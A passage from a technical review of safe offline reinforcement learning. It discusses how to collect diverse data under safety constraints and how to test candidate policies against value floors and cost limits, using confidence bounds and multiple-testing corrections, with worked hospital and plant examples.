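This formula has two weaknesses that the paper does not discuss in detail. First, the penalty can never exceed c, so a policy that gains more than α_s × c per step by leaving the zone has an incentive to leave. The penalty is also nearly flat far outside the zone, so training hardly pulls the policy back from there. Second, the formula relies on a normal distribution, which can give high scores to actions that do not appear in the data. If half the logged patients had dose 0 and half had dose 4, the fitted mean and standard deviation would both be 2, and a dose of 2 would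 get the highest possible score even though no patient had received it.

Diverse data collection makes such mixtures more likely, because each round adds records from policies designed to act differently. Najib and colleagues notice that as varied actions enter the log, the fitted distribution widens and the constraint loosens from one round to the next. They intended the constraint to be more permissive where past actions varied. But it depends only on which actions are in the log, so an action that did harm in one round still loosens it for the next.

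The third form builds *state bounds* into the policy. An expert sets a safe range for certain variables, and the policy rescales its output to keep each variable's next value in that range. Suppose a machine's velocity is 65, its safe range is 30 to 70, and an action can change it by −10 to +10. The permitted actions run from −10 to +5. The rescaling turns an intended +10 into +5 and an intended 0 into −2.5, so it alters even actions that were already safe.

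Bounds are the strictest of the three limits, because no amount of reward can offset a violation. They work only where an action changes the variable in a known, linear way. For example, they could keep an infusion pump's rate in range, but not the patient's blood pressure, because nobody knows exactly how it responds to the drug.

Najib and colleagues first tried the imitation penalty in a two-dimensional grid, where the logged policy walks to the nearer of two goals and the highest reward lies elsewhere. With a weight of 0.4 on reward and 0.6 on imitation, a single policy mostly copied the logged one, with slight changes of direction. Adding the diversity term produced visibly different policies that still showed the logged policy's influence. The evidence is maps of the policies after a single round, with no numerical comparison.

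The larger experiments used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that stands in for a real plant. Ten policies ran for 200 steps each in every round. One experiment used state bounds of 30 to 70 and began with random actions inside them. The other used the soft constraint and began with a policy that steered towards a fixed point, with 33% randomness. The table gives the cost of the first policy (lower is better) with its standard error:

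| Round | Bounds, no diversity term | Bounds, diversity term | Soft constraint, no diversity term | Soft constraint, diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 ± 2.6 | 204.3 ± 2.4 | 199.8 ± 3.4 | 198.7 ± 3.5 |
| 2 | 194.0 ± 4.5 | 190.6 ± 1.0 | 197.4 ± 3.8 | 197.0 ± 1.6 |
| 3 | 189.2 ± 2.0 | 186.5 ± 1.5 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |
| 4 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 | – | – |

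With bounds, the diversity term made no difference in the first round and seemed to help later, as one would expect if it works by improving the data. The simulator's predictions were also closer to the true costs in that experiment, but not in the one with the soft constraint. However, the final gap with bounds was 6.2, with a standard error of about 5, and the gap of 2.8 under the soft constraint was much smaller than its error. The paper gives the number of repetitions as three in the text and six in the table's caption, and either is too few to establish whether the diversity term helps.

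A bigger problem for anyone choosing behaviour policies is that the scores cover only the exempt policy. The other nine collected most of the data, but the table omits their costs, which a plant operator would want to know before agreeing to run those policies.

The first two forms of limit also depend on the simulator, because they check actions in simulated states. If the real plant reaches other states, the policy will act in them without having been checked there. To allow for simulator errors, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw several plausible models of the system and require a policy to satisfy the safety constraints in all of them. If one model predicts that a motor will warm by 2 degrees and another by 6, the policy must stay within the temperature limit in both cases. They prove that safety holds with high probability under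 certain regularity conditions, and they tested the method on real robots. Simulator errors can affect precision as well as safety. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) warns that a behaviour policy designed in a simulator to give precise estimates may still give imprecise ones in reality.

### Perturbing a policy along conjugate directions

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues started from a policy that was already running and learning by *policy gradient*. In this method, an algorithm repeatedly estimates which change to the policy's parameters φ would raise its return, and takes a small step in that direction. A single policy collects data with little variety, so they run k altered copies alongside the main policy, each with slightly different parameters φ + ε.

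The limit is on how much each alteration ε changes behaviour. The *Fisher information matrix* F describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to the parameters, and for small alterations

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\phi+\varepsilon})\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top F\varepsilon .$$

Every copy must keep this quantity within a radius r. Two alterations are *conjugate* if εᵢᵀFεⱼ = 0. This is like being perpendicular, except that it refers to the effect on behaviour and not to the parameters themselves. For two copies at the full radius, the divergence between them is approximately

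$$\tfrac12(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)^\top F(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)=2r-\varepsilon_i^\top F\varepsilon_j .$$

Identical alterations give 0, conjugate ones give 2r, and exactly opposite ones give 4r.

Cohen and colleagues prove that conjugate alterations maximise the sum of these divergences over all pairs. They write every alteration as a combination of conjugate directions with non-negative coefficients. If two alterations share a direction, the overlap reduces the distance between them, so the sum is largest when each alteration has its own direction.

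The result depends heavily on the coefficients being non-negative. Without that assumption, multiplying out the sum for k copies at the full radius gives

$$\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)^\top F(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)=k^2r-\tfrac12 S^\top FS,\qquad S=\sum_i\varepsilon_i .$$

Any set of alterations that adds up to zero therefore reaches the maximum, k²r. Cohen and colleagues' set does so because it includes the negative of each conjugate direction. Random directions with their negatives also reach the maximum, as do ten copies of one alteration plus ten copies of its opposite, which amount to only two distinct policies. Like the average distances in the previous section, the sum over pairs can be high even when the policies are clustered.

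A better argument for conjugate directions is that they keep every pair of copies at least 2r apart. With 20 copies, no arrangement could keep every pair more than about 2.1r apart, because the distances between the 190 pairs add up to at most 400r.

Finding the directions takes almost no extra computation. The method builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that already solves a system of equations involving F. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which generates conjugate directions along the way. Cohen and colleagues keep these directions, stretch each one until it reaches the radius, and add its negative. They shrink the radius as training goes on, because fewer policies perform about equally well when the main policy is close to the best.

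They tested the method on three simulated walking and hopping robots, using 20 altered copies of the main policy for the Hopper and 40 for the Walker and HalfCheetah. Each policy, including the main one, collected 1,000 steps per iteration. One control was ordinary TRPO, which collected the same total number of steps with a single policy. The other used random alterations, also paired with their negatives and kept within the same radius. The reported returns are averaged over all the policies that ran, so unlike the Siemens scores, they include any reward lost to exploring.

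| Robot | Total pairwise KL, conjugate | Total pairwise KL, random | Return compared with both controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 53.5 | 38.1 | Significantly higher |
| Walker | 82.7 | 77.6 | Higher, not significantly |
| HalfCheetah | 192.5 | 156.1 | Significantly higher |

The figures are averages over ten runs. The return was not significantly higher for the Walker, which also had the smallest gap in divergence, but three robots are too few to establish a relationship between the two. In another experiment on the Hopper, Cohen and colleagues kept the total number of steps fixed and cut the number of copies from 20 to 10, 4 and 2. Average performance fell and became more variable with each cut. This is good evidence that the variety of the data mattered, not just the amount.

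It's less clear why conjugate directions beat random ones. Both sets included negatives, so the formula above predicts the same total divergence for both. The measured gap must come either from something the approximation leaves out or from random alterations that stopped short of the radius.

As a safety limit, the radius can allow actions that the original policy never takes. If a copy of the policy takes such an action 18% of the time and scales down the probabilities of all the others, the KL divergence from the original to the copy is −ln 0.82, or 0.198. That is within the radius of 0.2 that Cohen and colleagues used at first for two of the robots. A mask would forbid the action outright. Cohen and colleagues' policies choose continuous actions from a bell curve and never rule any out completely, so this case matters mainly for discrete actions, such as treatments.

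The radius also limits the average divergence per step, and this divergence adds up over a trajectory. A divergence of 0.2 at each of 100 steps adds up to 20. If data from the copy are used to evaluate the main policy with whole-trajectory weights, the inequality in the previous section implies that the second moment of the importance weights is at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Two policies can therefore look close by this measure and still be useless for evaluating each other. Closeness to the main policy is also reassuring only if the main policy is good. In these experiments, training could start from a random policy, which is harmless in a simulator.

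### Newer limits on diversity

*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) measures how the ESS changes when such a limit is missing. The method trains one leader and five followers in thousands of copies of a simulated robot. The followers explore, and the leader learns from everyone's data through importance weights. The method limits the KL divergence from each follower to the leader, the opposite direction to the one Cohen and colleagues limit. This divergence is infinite if a follower takes an action the leader never takes. To keep the followers from bunching together, the method also rewards them when a classifier can identify the acting policy from a state and action.

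On a task with a simulated hand, the ESS was 2% of the data without the KL limit and between 76% and 94% with it, depending on the limit's strength. On a second task, the limit raised the ESS from 11% to between 72% and 94%. These runs left out the classifier reward to isolate the effect of the limit. If the six policies collected equal amounts of data, the leader's own data made up about 17% of the total. In that case, without the limit, adding the followers' data with these weights gave the leader a lower ESS than using its own data alone.

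These weights are for single actions, and weights for whole trajectories would be far more uneven, so the high percentages are weak evidence about a hospital or a plant. In addition, the aim was to train the leader, and closeness to one leader is useful for OPE only if the target policies resemble it. Still, the experiment clearly shows diversity reducing the value of the data. The full method scored higher than its predecessor without the limit on four of the six hand and arm tasks, with no significant difference on the other two.

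Other recent methods set different limits. *Trajectory First* (2025) searches for varied trajectories before training a set of policies to preserve that variety while keeping their return near the best possible. This requires an estimate of the best possible return, which the paper identifies as the key to learning. *Dual-Force* (2025) works from logged data and requires policies to imitate existing behaviour rather than keep their return near the best possible. It needs no estimate of the best return, but its results depend on the quality of the behaviour imitated. When the target policies are known in advance, designers can skip a general search for diversity. *Clustered KL-barycenter design for policy evaluation* (2025) groups the targets into clusters and designs one behaviour policy per cluster.

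### From a limit to a test

All these methods limit the search without testing the policies it finds. A mask ensures that each action has some precedent, and a KL radius keeps behaviour close to a known policy, but neither gives the probability that the new policy's value is above a floor. In the SODA-RL results, the three policies from the full method had an average estimated value of 35.43, compared with 37.90 for the clinicians. A hospital that set the floor at the clinicians' value would have had no grounds to accept the set, although every action in it had passed the mask.

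Without a limit, the search would often find no policy that could be tested. A statistical test needs data about what the candidate would do, and a limit keeps the search where such data exist. With the mask, 22 out of 28 policies had a usable ESS, compared with 2 out of 28 without it. A limit can also reduce the number of candidates, which matters because testing many policies on the same data makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. *SNPL* (2025) first prunes a class of policies and then computes a lower confidence bound for each remaining policy, with a correction for the selection. It chooses among the policies whose bounds meet the requirement, and returns the baseline policy if none do.

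*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) checks a policy against a safety floor during training. It studies a recommender system with new items that the logging policy has never shown. The algorithm trains a new policy on one half of the log and, after each step, uses the other half to compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's value. If the bound is below the floor, the algorithm strengthens a term that makes the policy imitate logged actions that earned rewards. If the bound is above the floor, it weakens that term. The full method, DEPSUE, repeats this over a few deployments. The floor applies to the average over all deployments so far, so a good early policy leaves a later one some room to explore more.

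The experiments tested DEPSUE on a document-labelling dataset converted into a recommendation problem, with 8,000 familiar actions and 2,000 new ones. They covered three logging policies, from poor to nearly optimal, and one, two or five deployments. Two methods without a safety test fell below the floor in all 30 runs with every logging policy. DEPSUE had no violations in eight of its nine settings. In the ninth, which combined the best logging policy with five deployments, it had two violations in 30 runs.

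The trade-off was that DEPSUE explored less. New actions made up between 1% and 11% of its choices, compared with 12% to 30% for the untested methods. With the best logging policy, even a crude rule that explored at random 5% of the time tried more new actions than DEPSUE, and it had no violations either.

The estimator explains much of this. The log contains no rewards for new actions, and the plain importance-sampling estimate behind the bound counts those rewards as zero. If the floor is 95% of the logging policy's value, a policy that otherwise copies the logging policy can choose new actions at most 5% of the time without failing, however much data there is. Weighted importance sampling caused the opposite problem with the unmasked hospital policies by leaving out the unseen treatments and evaluating the policies on the rest. When rewards can't be negative, the plain estimate is the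 safer choice for a test because zero is the lowest value an unseen action could have.

DEPSUE's use of data is more questionable. As Kiyohara and colleagues say, the confidence bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the half of the log used to test it. But the result of each check determines how strongly the next step imitates the log, so over many steps the policy adapts to the test data as well. SODA-RL has a milder version of this problem because it used the same 3,142 stays to discard policies and to score the rest. It would be cleaner to reserve some trajectories for a final test after the search is over.

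## Testing a policy's safety from logged data

A safety test must give the probability that a new policy is worse than the floor, using only data from policies that have already run. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower bound on a policy's value from such data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas and colleagues, 2015) uses the bound to decide whether a policy may run.

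The procedure rescales every return to lie between 0 and 1 and then forms the weighted returns Xᵢ = wᵢRᵢ, which have an expected value of V(π) under full coverage. The analyst uses n weighted returns to compute a lower bound L that is at or below V(π) with probability at least 1−δ, and runs the policy only if L reaches the floor. A policy whose value is below the floor can pass only if L is above that value, which happens with probability at most δ. The test does not guarantee that policies that meet the floor will pass, and most of them fail when data are scarce.

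For the 100 invented patients in the first section, the Xᵢ averaged 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the doctors. Whether that difference is enough to run the new policy depends on how far L lies below 0.62.

### Three lower bounds

Importance-weighted returns are hard to bound because a few can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues simulated 100,000 trajectories of the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, subtracts an amount proportional to the largest possible value from the sample average, so it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on a true average that cannot be negative.

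Their solution was to cut off the tail. Choose a threshold c and replace each Xᵢ by Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound for the Y's is also a lower bound for V(π). With a single threshold, the bound is

$$L=\bar Y-s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where Ȳ and s_Y are the mean and standard deviation of the Y's. A high threshold makes the last term large, and a low one removes too much of the mean. On the mountain car data the best threshold was about 100, and the 95% lower bound was 0.154. The threshold must not depend on the numbers it truncates, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

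This *concentration inequality* suits data from a diverse set of policies because it requires the trajectories to be independent but allows them to come from different behaviour policies. An older bound by Anderson, which gave 0.055 on the same data, requires them all to come from one policy. The inequality also remains valid if coverage fails, since missing actions can only lower the estimate.

The second method, Student's t-test, treats the sample mean as normally distributed:

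$$L=\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_X}{\sqrt n}.$$

The multiplier t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. The third method, the *bootstrap*, estimates the distribution of the mean by drawing new samples with replacement from the recorded Xᵢ. Thomas and colleagues draw 2,000 such samples and use a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew.

The three methods give quite different answers for the invented ward:

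| Method | Lower bound from 100 patients | Patients needed to reach 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | 0.16 | 1,700 |
| Student's t | 0.46 | 415 |
| Bootstrap (BCa, approximate) | 0.48 | 360 |

The last column assumes that the sample's proportions stay the same as the sample grows. The concentration figures use the best threshold of at least 1 for each sample size and leave out the patients needed to choose it. A sample of 100 patients is too small with any of the methods.

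The amount of data needed varies even more across published tests. On mountain car, the batch algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* could confirm a better policy with the concentration inequality from 900 trajectories, or from 400 with a more cautious search. An incremental version using the bootstrap confirmed improvements from as few as 50. Online advertising required far more data. Thomas and colleagues tested a policy for choosing between two classes of advertisement in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The policy's true value was about 0.086 clicks per trajectory of up to 20 steps, compared with 0.0765 for the existing policy. The concentration inequality needed 2 million trajectories to confirm any improvement with 95% confidence, giving a lower bound of 0.077. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. Collecting that much data was feasible for a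 site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but no hospital has so many patients with low blood pressure.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the confidence that the policy's value exceeds a given floor. Thomas and colleagues plotted this confidence for every possible floor so that a manager could weigh the chance of a small loss against the chance of a gain before choosing a threshold.

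### Why the t-test is only "semi-safe"

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *safe* if it keeps to the accepted risk δ while assuming only that the environment is a Markov decision process, possibly with parts of the state hidden. This assumption implies that the environment doesn't change over time. An algorithm is *semi-safe* if it would be safe were some further reasonable but false assumption true. The t-test is semi-safe because it assumes that the mean of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which is not exactly true for a finite sample. The bootstrap is semi-safe because it treats a finite sample as if it exactly reproduced the distribution it came from.

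With weighted returns, the t-test is usually too strict. The rare large values raise the standard deviation along with the mean, so samples with a misleadingly high mean tend to have a wide margin too. For data as skewed as the invented ward's, an approximate calculation gives a true error rate of about 3% instead of 5%. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution with a known mean. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew. The bootstrap's stayed close to 5%, and the concentration inequality produced no errors in the 100,000 trials.

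The t-test can also be too lenient. Suppose a new policy treats patients just as the doctors do, except in ways that don't affect the weights, and its return is 1 for 99% of patients and 0 for the rest. About 37% of samples of 100 patients contain no bad outcome. The standard deviation in those samples is zero, so the t-test gives a lower bound of 1, above the true value of 0.99. The bootstrap gives the same bound. The concentration inequality still subtracts its last term, which is 0.087 for c = 1.

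A recent study shows that a bootstrap's errors can be large in small samples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a policy's value from recorded frequencies of transitions and rewards, without importance weights. They compared three ways of generating the bootstrap samples. One resamples whole trajectories and another resamples individual steps. The third, their own proposal, simulates new trajectories from a model fitted to the data. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, 95% intervals contained the true value at these rates:

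| Trajectories | Whole trajectories | Individual steps | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 99% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| 200 | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| 500 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 94% |

Each rate comes from only 100 repetitions, so differences of a few points mean little, but 72% is well short of 95%. The intervals from 50 trajectories were also hundreds of points wide, compared with about 2.5 points from 1,000, so width did not make an interval reliable here. The rates count misses on both sides, but only an interval that lies too high would let a bad policy pass. In the study's other environment, the fitted model did better. With 100 trajectories, its 95% intervals averaged 1.36 wide and contained the true value 93% of the time, while those from resampling whole trajectories averaged 1.53 wide and contained it 92% of the time.

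Researchers accept these risks because the safe alternative, a concentration inequality, often needs more data than they have. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) makes this argument for robotics, where collecting enough runs would be impractical. Simulated trajectories can also supplement scarce data, and *PERRY* (2025) proposes two kinds of confidence interval for mixtures of real and synthetic data.

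The floor is another source of error. The experiments in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* set it to an estimate of the initial policy's value, which the test then treated as exact. In the invented ward, the doctors' 0.54 comes from 100 patients and has a standard error of 0.05, more than half of the apparent improvement. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by testing the difference between the two policies. For the ward, this means replacing wᵢRᵢ with (wᵢ − 1)Rᵢ and testing whether the average exceeds zero. The t-test then needs about 280 patients instead of 415, even though it now allows for uncertainty in the doctors' value. Patients treated the same way under both policies contribute nothing to the difference, so they add no noise.

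### Testing a cost limit

The same methods can test whether a policy's expected cost stays within a limit, but it is dangerous to simply weight the recorded costs, compute an upper bound, and pass the policy if the bound is below the limit. Truncating large values lowers the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. Skew also raises the test's error rate. With 100 patients and weighted costs as skewed as the ward's weighted returns, a nominal 5% t-test would err about 7% of the time. If the log contains no case of the harmful action, every weighted cost is zero and the policy passes, however often it would take that action.

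Converting the cost into a reward is safer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that returns which can be negative must be shifted and rescaled, using a known lower limit, before the truncated bound applies. A cost is a negative return, so it needs the same treatment. If the cost C of a trajectory can't exceed C_max, then G = 1 − C/C_max lies between 0 and 1, and expected cost is within the limit exactly when the expected value of G is at least 1 − limit/C_max. Missing data now lower the estimate of G, so a policy that favours unseen actions tends to fail the safety test.

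This protection requires a lot of data. Suppose treatment lasts 72 hours and the limit is an average of two hours on a dangerously high dose. The floor for G is then 1 − 2/72, or 0.972. Even if no patient gets the high dose, so that G is always 1, passing the test still requires showing that the weighted average of G, which is now just the average importance weight, exceeds 0.972. If the weights have a second moment of 2, which halves the effective sample size, the t-test needs about 3,500 patients, whereas the direct method would pass the same policy with ten patients or even with no data.

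A policy may have to meet both a floor on its value and a limit on its cost. Both tests can use δ without correction, as long as the policy runs only after passing both. A policy that violates one of the conditions would still have to pass the test for that condition, which has a probability of at most δ.

*Seldonian algorithms*, which Thomas and others named and described in *Science* in 2019, generalise this approach. For each unwanted behaviour, the user defines a function g(π) that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and sets an accepted risk. The algorithm must keep the probability of returning a policy with g(π) > 0 within that risk, and it may return no solution. To set a floor v₀ on value, the user defines g(π) = v₀ − V(π). For a cost limit, g(π) is the expected cost minus the limit. Users can therefore state what they want to prevent instead of adjusting the reward until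 the behaviour disappears.

These tests still concern averages over patients. *Simultaneous Statistical Inference for Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Fan and Wu, 2025) constructs bounds that hold for all starting states at once. In principle, these could show that a policy with a good average is bad for patients who arrive in a particular condition. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) addresses single decisions and gives *prediction intervals*, which are meant to contain an individual outcome rather than the average. Its guarantee holds in finite samples without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. But the method discards part of the data to correct for the difference between policies, which widens the intervals.

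### Separate data for search and test

The bounds above are valid for a policy chosen without using the test data. A search that uses the same data can find a policy that scores well by chance. Suppose each ward patient's record is detailed enough to identify that patient. The search could then construct a policy that repeats the recorded treatment for every patient who recovered and gives the opposite treatment to everyone else. The 40 fluids patients who recovered have weight 1/0.8 = 1.25, the 14 vasopressor patients who recovered have weight 1/0.2 = 5, and everyone else has weight 0. The estimated value is (40 × 1.25 + 14 × 5)/100 = 1.2, although a recovery rate cannot exceed 1. The t-test gives a lower bound of 0.93, so the policy passes a floor of 0.54, even though there is no reason to expect it to help a new patient.

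Thomas and colleagues use one fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. With 1,000 trajectories, the search uses 200. Of the remaining 800, 40 are used to set the threshold in the concentration inequality and 760 to compute the bound. The test gets the larger share because a tight bound requires many trajectories, and finding a better candidate doesn't help if it can't pass the test.

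For each policy it considers, the search also predicts from the training data what the lower bound would be with as many trajectories as the test set contains. It selects the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the test, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none are. With few trajectories, these predictions are too optimistic, and the chosen policy often fails the real test. The more cautious search mentioned above, which more than halved the data needed on mountain car, keeps the candidate close to the initial policy by mixing the two policies' action probabilities, and uses cross-validation within the training set to decide how close. With an equal mixture, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time ends up with a probability between 20% and 70%.

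Keeping the training and test sets separate is harder when testing and collection repeat. Results on the first test set decide which policy runs next, and that policy's trajectories help train the next candidate. If the old test set is reused, it tests a candidate that its results indirectly influenced. Thomas and colleagues describe one algorithm that discards the test set after each success and another that keeps it. Their proof covers only the first, but they recommend the second because they expect the bias to be small and the gain in data to be large. In their experiments with the second algorithm, which used a nominal 5% risk, the error rate was zero in two domains and below 0.6% in the third. These results are reassuring, but all three domains were simulated.

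Some researchers avoid the split by making the bound hold for every policy the search could return. Yin, Bai and Wang (2021), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive such bounds for a whole class of policies, but the margin for each policy is wider. *SNPL* instead relies on *algorithmic stability*, which means that changing one record hardly affects which policy the search selects. The selection then depends little on chance patterns in the data, so a smaller correction is enough.

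*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the same split but a different kind of candidate policy. Its learning algorithm may decline to recommend an action for some people, leaving the baseline policy to decide for them. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the algorithm returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

### Testing many candidates

Finding a diverse set of policies requires testing many candidates, and each test adds a chance of error. If 20 policies all have values exactly at the floor and each has an independent test with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A separate test set doesn't prevent this, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests even when each test is valid on its own.

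The *Bonferroni* correction divides the accepted risk by the number of candidates, so each of 20 policies has to pass with δ = 0.0025. The chance of any false pass is then at most 5%. With the t-test, a policy in the ward would need about 1,200 patients to pass instead of 415, or 2.9 times as many. With the concentration inequality, it would need only 1.8 times as many as before, because the inequality depends on the logarithm of δ, but it already needed 1,700 without the correction.

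The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure is more permissive. For each of r candidates, it calculates a p-value, the smallest δ at which that candidate would pass. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kδ/r, and passes the first k candidates. This limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of passes that are false (counted as zero if nothing passes).

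The two guarantees differ most when many candidates are good. Suppose ten of the 20 policies are good enough to always pass, and the other ten are exactly at the floor. With independent tests, the false discovery rate under Benjamini-Hochberg is 2.5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten borderline policies passes is about 24%. Under Bonferroni, that chance is about 2.5%. If all 20 policies are at the floor, every pass is false, so the share of passes that are false is either zero or one, and Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps the chance of any false pass to 5%.

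Cohen and colleagues used t-tests with Benjamini-Hochberg to select their diverse behaviour policies in 2018. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is also the expected share of trajectories collected under substandard policies if the passing policies share the trajectories equally. An average of 5% may be acceptable in advertising. But every policy that passes will run, so Bonferroni is the better choice in a hospital, where even one substandard treatment policy would be a serious failure. It limits the chance that any substandard policy passes. Both methods treat passing a policy slightly below the floor as the same error as passing a disastrous one.

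The 64% figure assumed independent tests, but all candidates are tested on the same trajectories. Twenty nearly identical policies would pass or fail together, so their chance of any false pass would be close to 5% even without a correction. Policies that prefer different actions can have negatively correlated estimates. In the ward, the estimates for "always give fluids" and "always give a vasopressor" have a correlation of about −0.33, because a patient who counts towards one has zero weight for the other. Bonferroni holds under any dependence between tests. The usual proof for Benjamini-Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, so it is least certain to apply to a diverse set. A version that holds under any dependence divides δ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r, which is about 3.6 for 20 candidates, and so loses much of the advantage over Bonferroni.

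A less wasteful method estimates the dependence from the data. Cho and colleagues do this for rules that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. They estimate the covariances between the cutoffs' improvements over the baseline, and use them to compute lower bounds that hold for all tested cutoffs at once. Testing several candidates helps because, when estimates are noisy, testing only one often leads to a failed test and no change of policy. On synthetic data and data from a French job-counselling programme, their methods detected better policies more often than existing methods did. The method is only semi-safe by the definition above, because its guarantee is asymptotic and the error rate approaches the accepted risk as the sample grows.

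### Unknown probabilities and repeated tests

Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, tested policies without knowing the behaviour policy's action probabilities. In each of up to ten rounds, they took 300 mountain car trajectories and used 20 to improve the policy and the other 280 to compute a 95% bootstrap lower bound on its return. The policy could replace the existing one once this bound exceeded the average return in the data.

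They compared three estimators inside the bootstrap. Weighted importance sampling, with action probabilities estimated from the test data, never confirmed a better policy, although two of the three learning algorithms had found one. The second estimator used a fitted model of the environment and didn't need action probabilities, and the third, *weighted doubly robust*, combined a model with importance weights. With one of the learning algorithms, the second and third estimators both confirmed an improvement by the fourth round. These results, averaged over 40 runs, support using a model when the target policy has moved far from the data. But mountain car is easy to model. If a model of a hospital is wrong, the bootstrap will measure the variation in its estimates but won't detect their bias.

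The risk of error accumulates over rounds of testing, even when each round uses new test data. Radi and colleagues used new data in every round and say that this avoids the multiple comparisons problem, but it only keeps a policy from being tested on data that shaped it. If the policies in all ten rounds were exactly at the floor, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For k rounds, the chance can reach kδ. (*High Confidence Policy Improvement* gives 2δ here, which is right only for two rounds.) To limit the overall risk, an analyst can divide δ among the rounds.

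Repeated testing as data arrive causes a related problem, even with one fixed candidate. If the analyst keeps recomputing an ordinary t-test bound and stops at the first success, a policy exactly at the floor will eventually pass. *Anytime-valid* bounds hold at all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can stop whenever the result is convincing. Versions for off-policy evaluation have appeared since about 2021.

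One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each trajectory that the policy is better than the floor v₀. After n trajectories the capital is

$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda(X_i-v_0)\bigr),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le\frac{1}{v_0}.$$

The stake λ is small enough that the capital can't become negative, since Xᵢ is never below zero. If the policy's value is at or below the floor, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the capital isn't expected to grow. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the policy passes as soon as the capital reaches 20.

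With a stake of 0.1 and the proportions of the invented ward, this takes about 820 patients, twice as many as the t-test needs but half as many as the concentration inequality needs. Like the concentration inequality, the betting test doesn't assume a normal distribution. It also doesn't need an upper limit on the weights. The stake must be set in advance or from earlier trajectories only. A poor choice means the test needs more patients, but doesn't make it less safe.

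The test is also valid when the behaviour policies change during collection in response to earlier results, provided each weight uses the probabilities of the policy that was running at the time. This suits the cycle of testing and collection, where later behaviour policies always depend on earlier data. The candidate must still be fixed before the first trajectory that counts towards its test.

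## Why very different policies are hard to confirm as safe

A candidate policy adds most to the data when it does things that earlier policies rarely did. But the safety test can only reweight records of what those earlier policies did, and few of those records resemble what such a candidate would do. These few get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. Its lower bound then usually drops far below the floor, so even a good candidate fails for lack of evidence.

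Suppose the baseline policy picks each of five treatments with probability 0.2, and a candidate always picks the third. A recorded decision has weight 1/0.2 = 5 if it matches the candidate and 0 if it doesn't, so the second moment of the weight is 0.2 × 25 = 5. Over ten decisions, the second moment is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, so an effective sample size (ESS) of 100 would take almost a billion trajectories. On average, only one recorded trajectory in 9.8 million matches the candidate at all ten decisions, so there is a 99.9% chance that a log of 10,000 contains no match. The plain estimate is then zero, and the candidate fails the safety check even if it is a good policy.

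### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

One remedy is to make the candidate less extreme by mixing it with the baseline. If a share α of each action probability comes from the baseline and the rest from the candidate, the second moment per decision is 1 + 4(1−α)². The last column of the table shows how this affects diversity, measured as the symmetric KL divergence per decision between two such mixtures whose candidates favour different treatments.

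| Baseline share | Probability of favourite treatment | Second moment, ten decisions | Trajectories for an ESS of 100 | KL between two mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 9.8 million | 980 million | infinite |
| 30% | 0.76 | 51,600 | 5.2 million | 1.78 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 21.6 | 2,200 | 0.34 |
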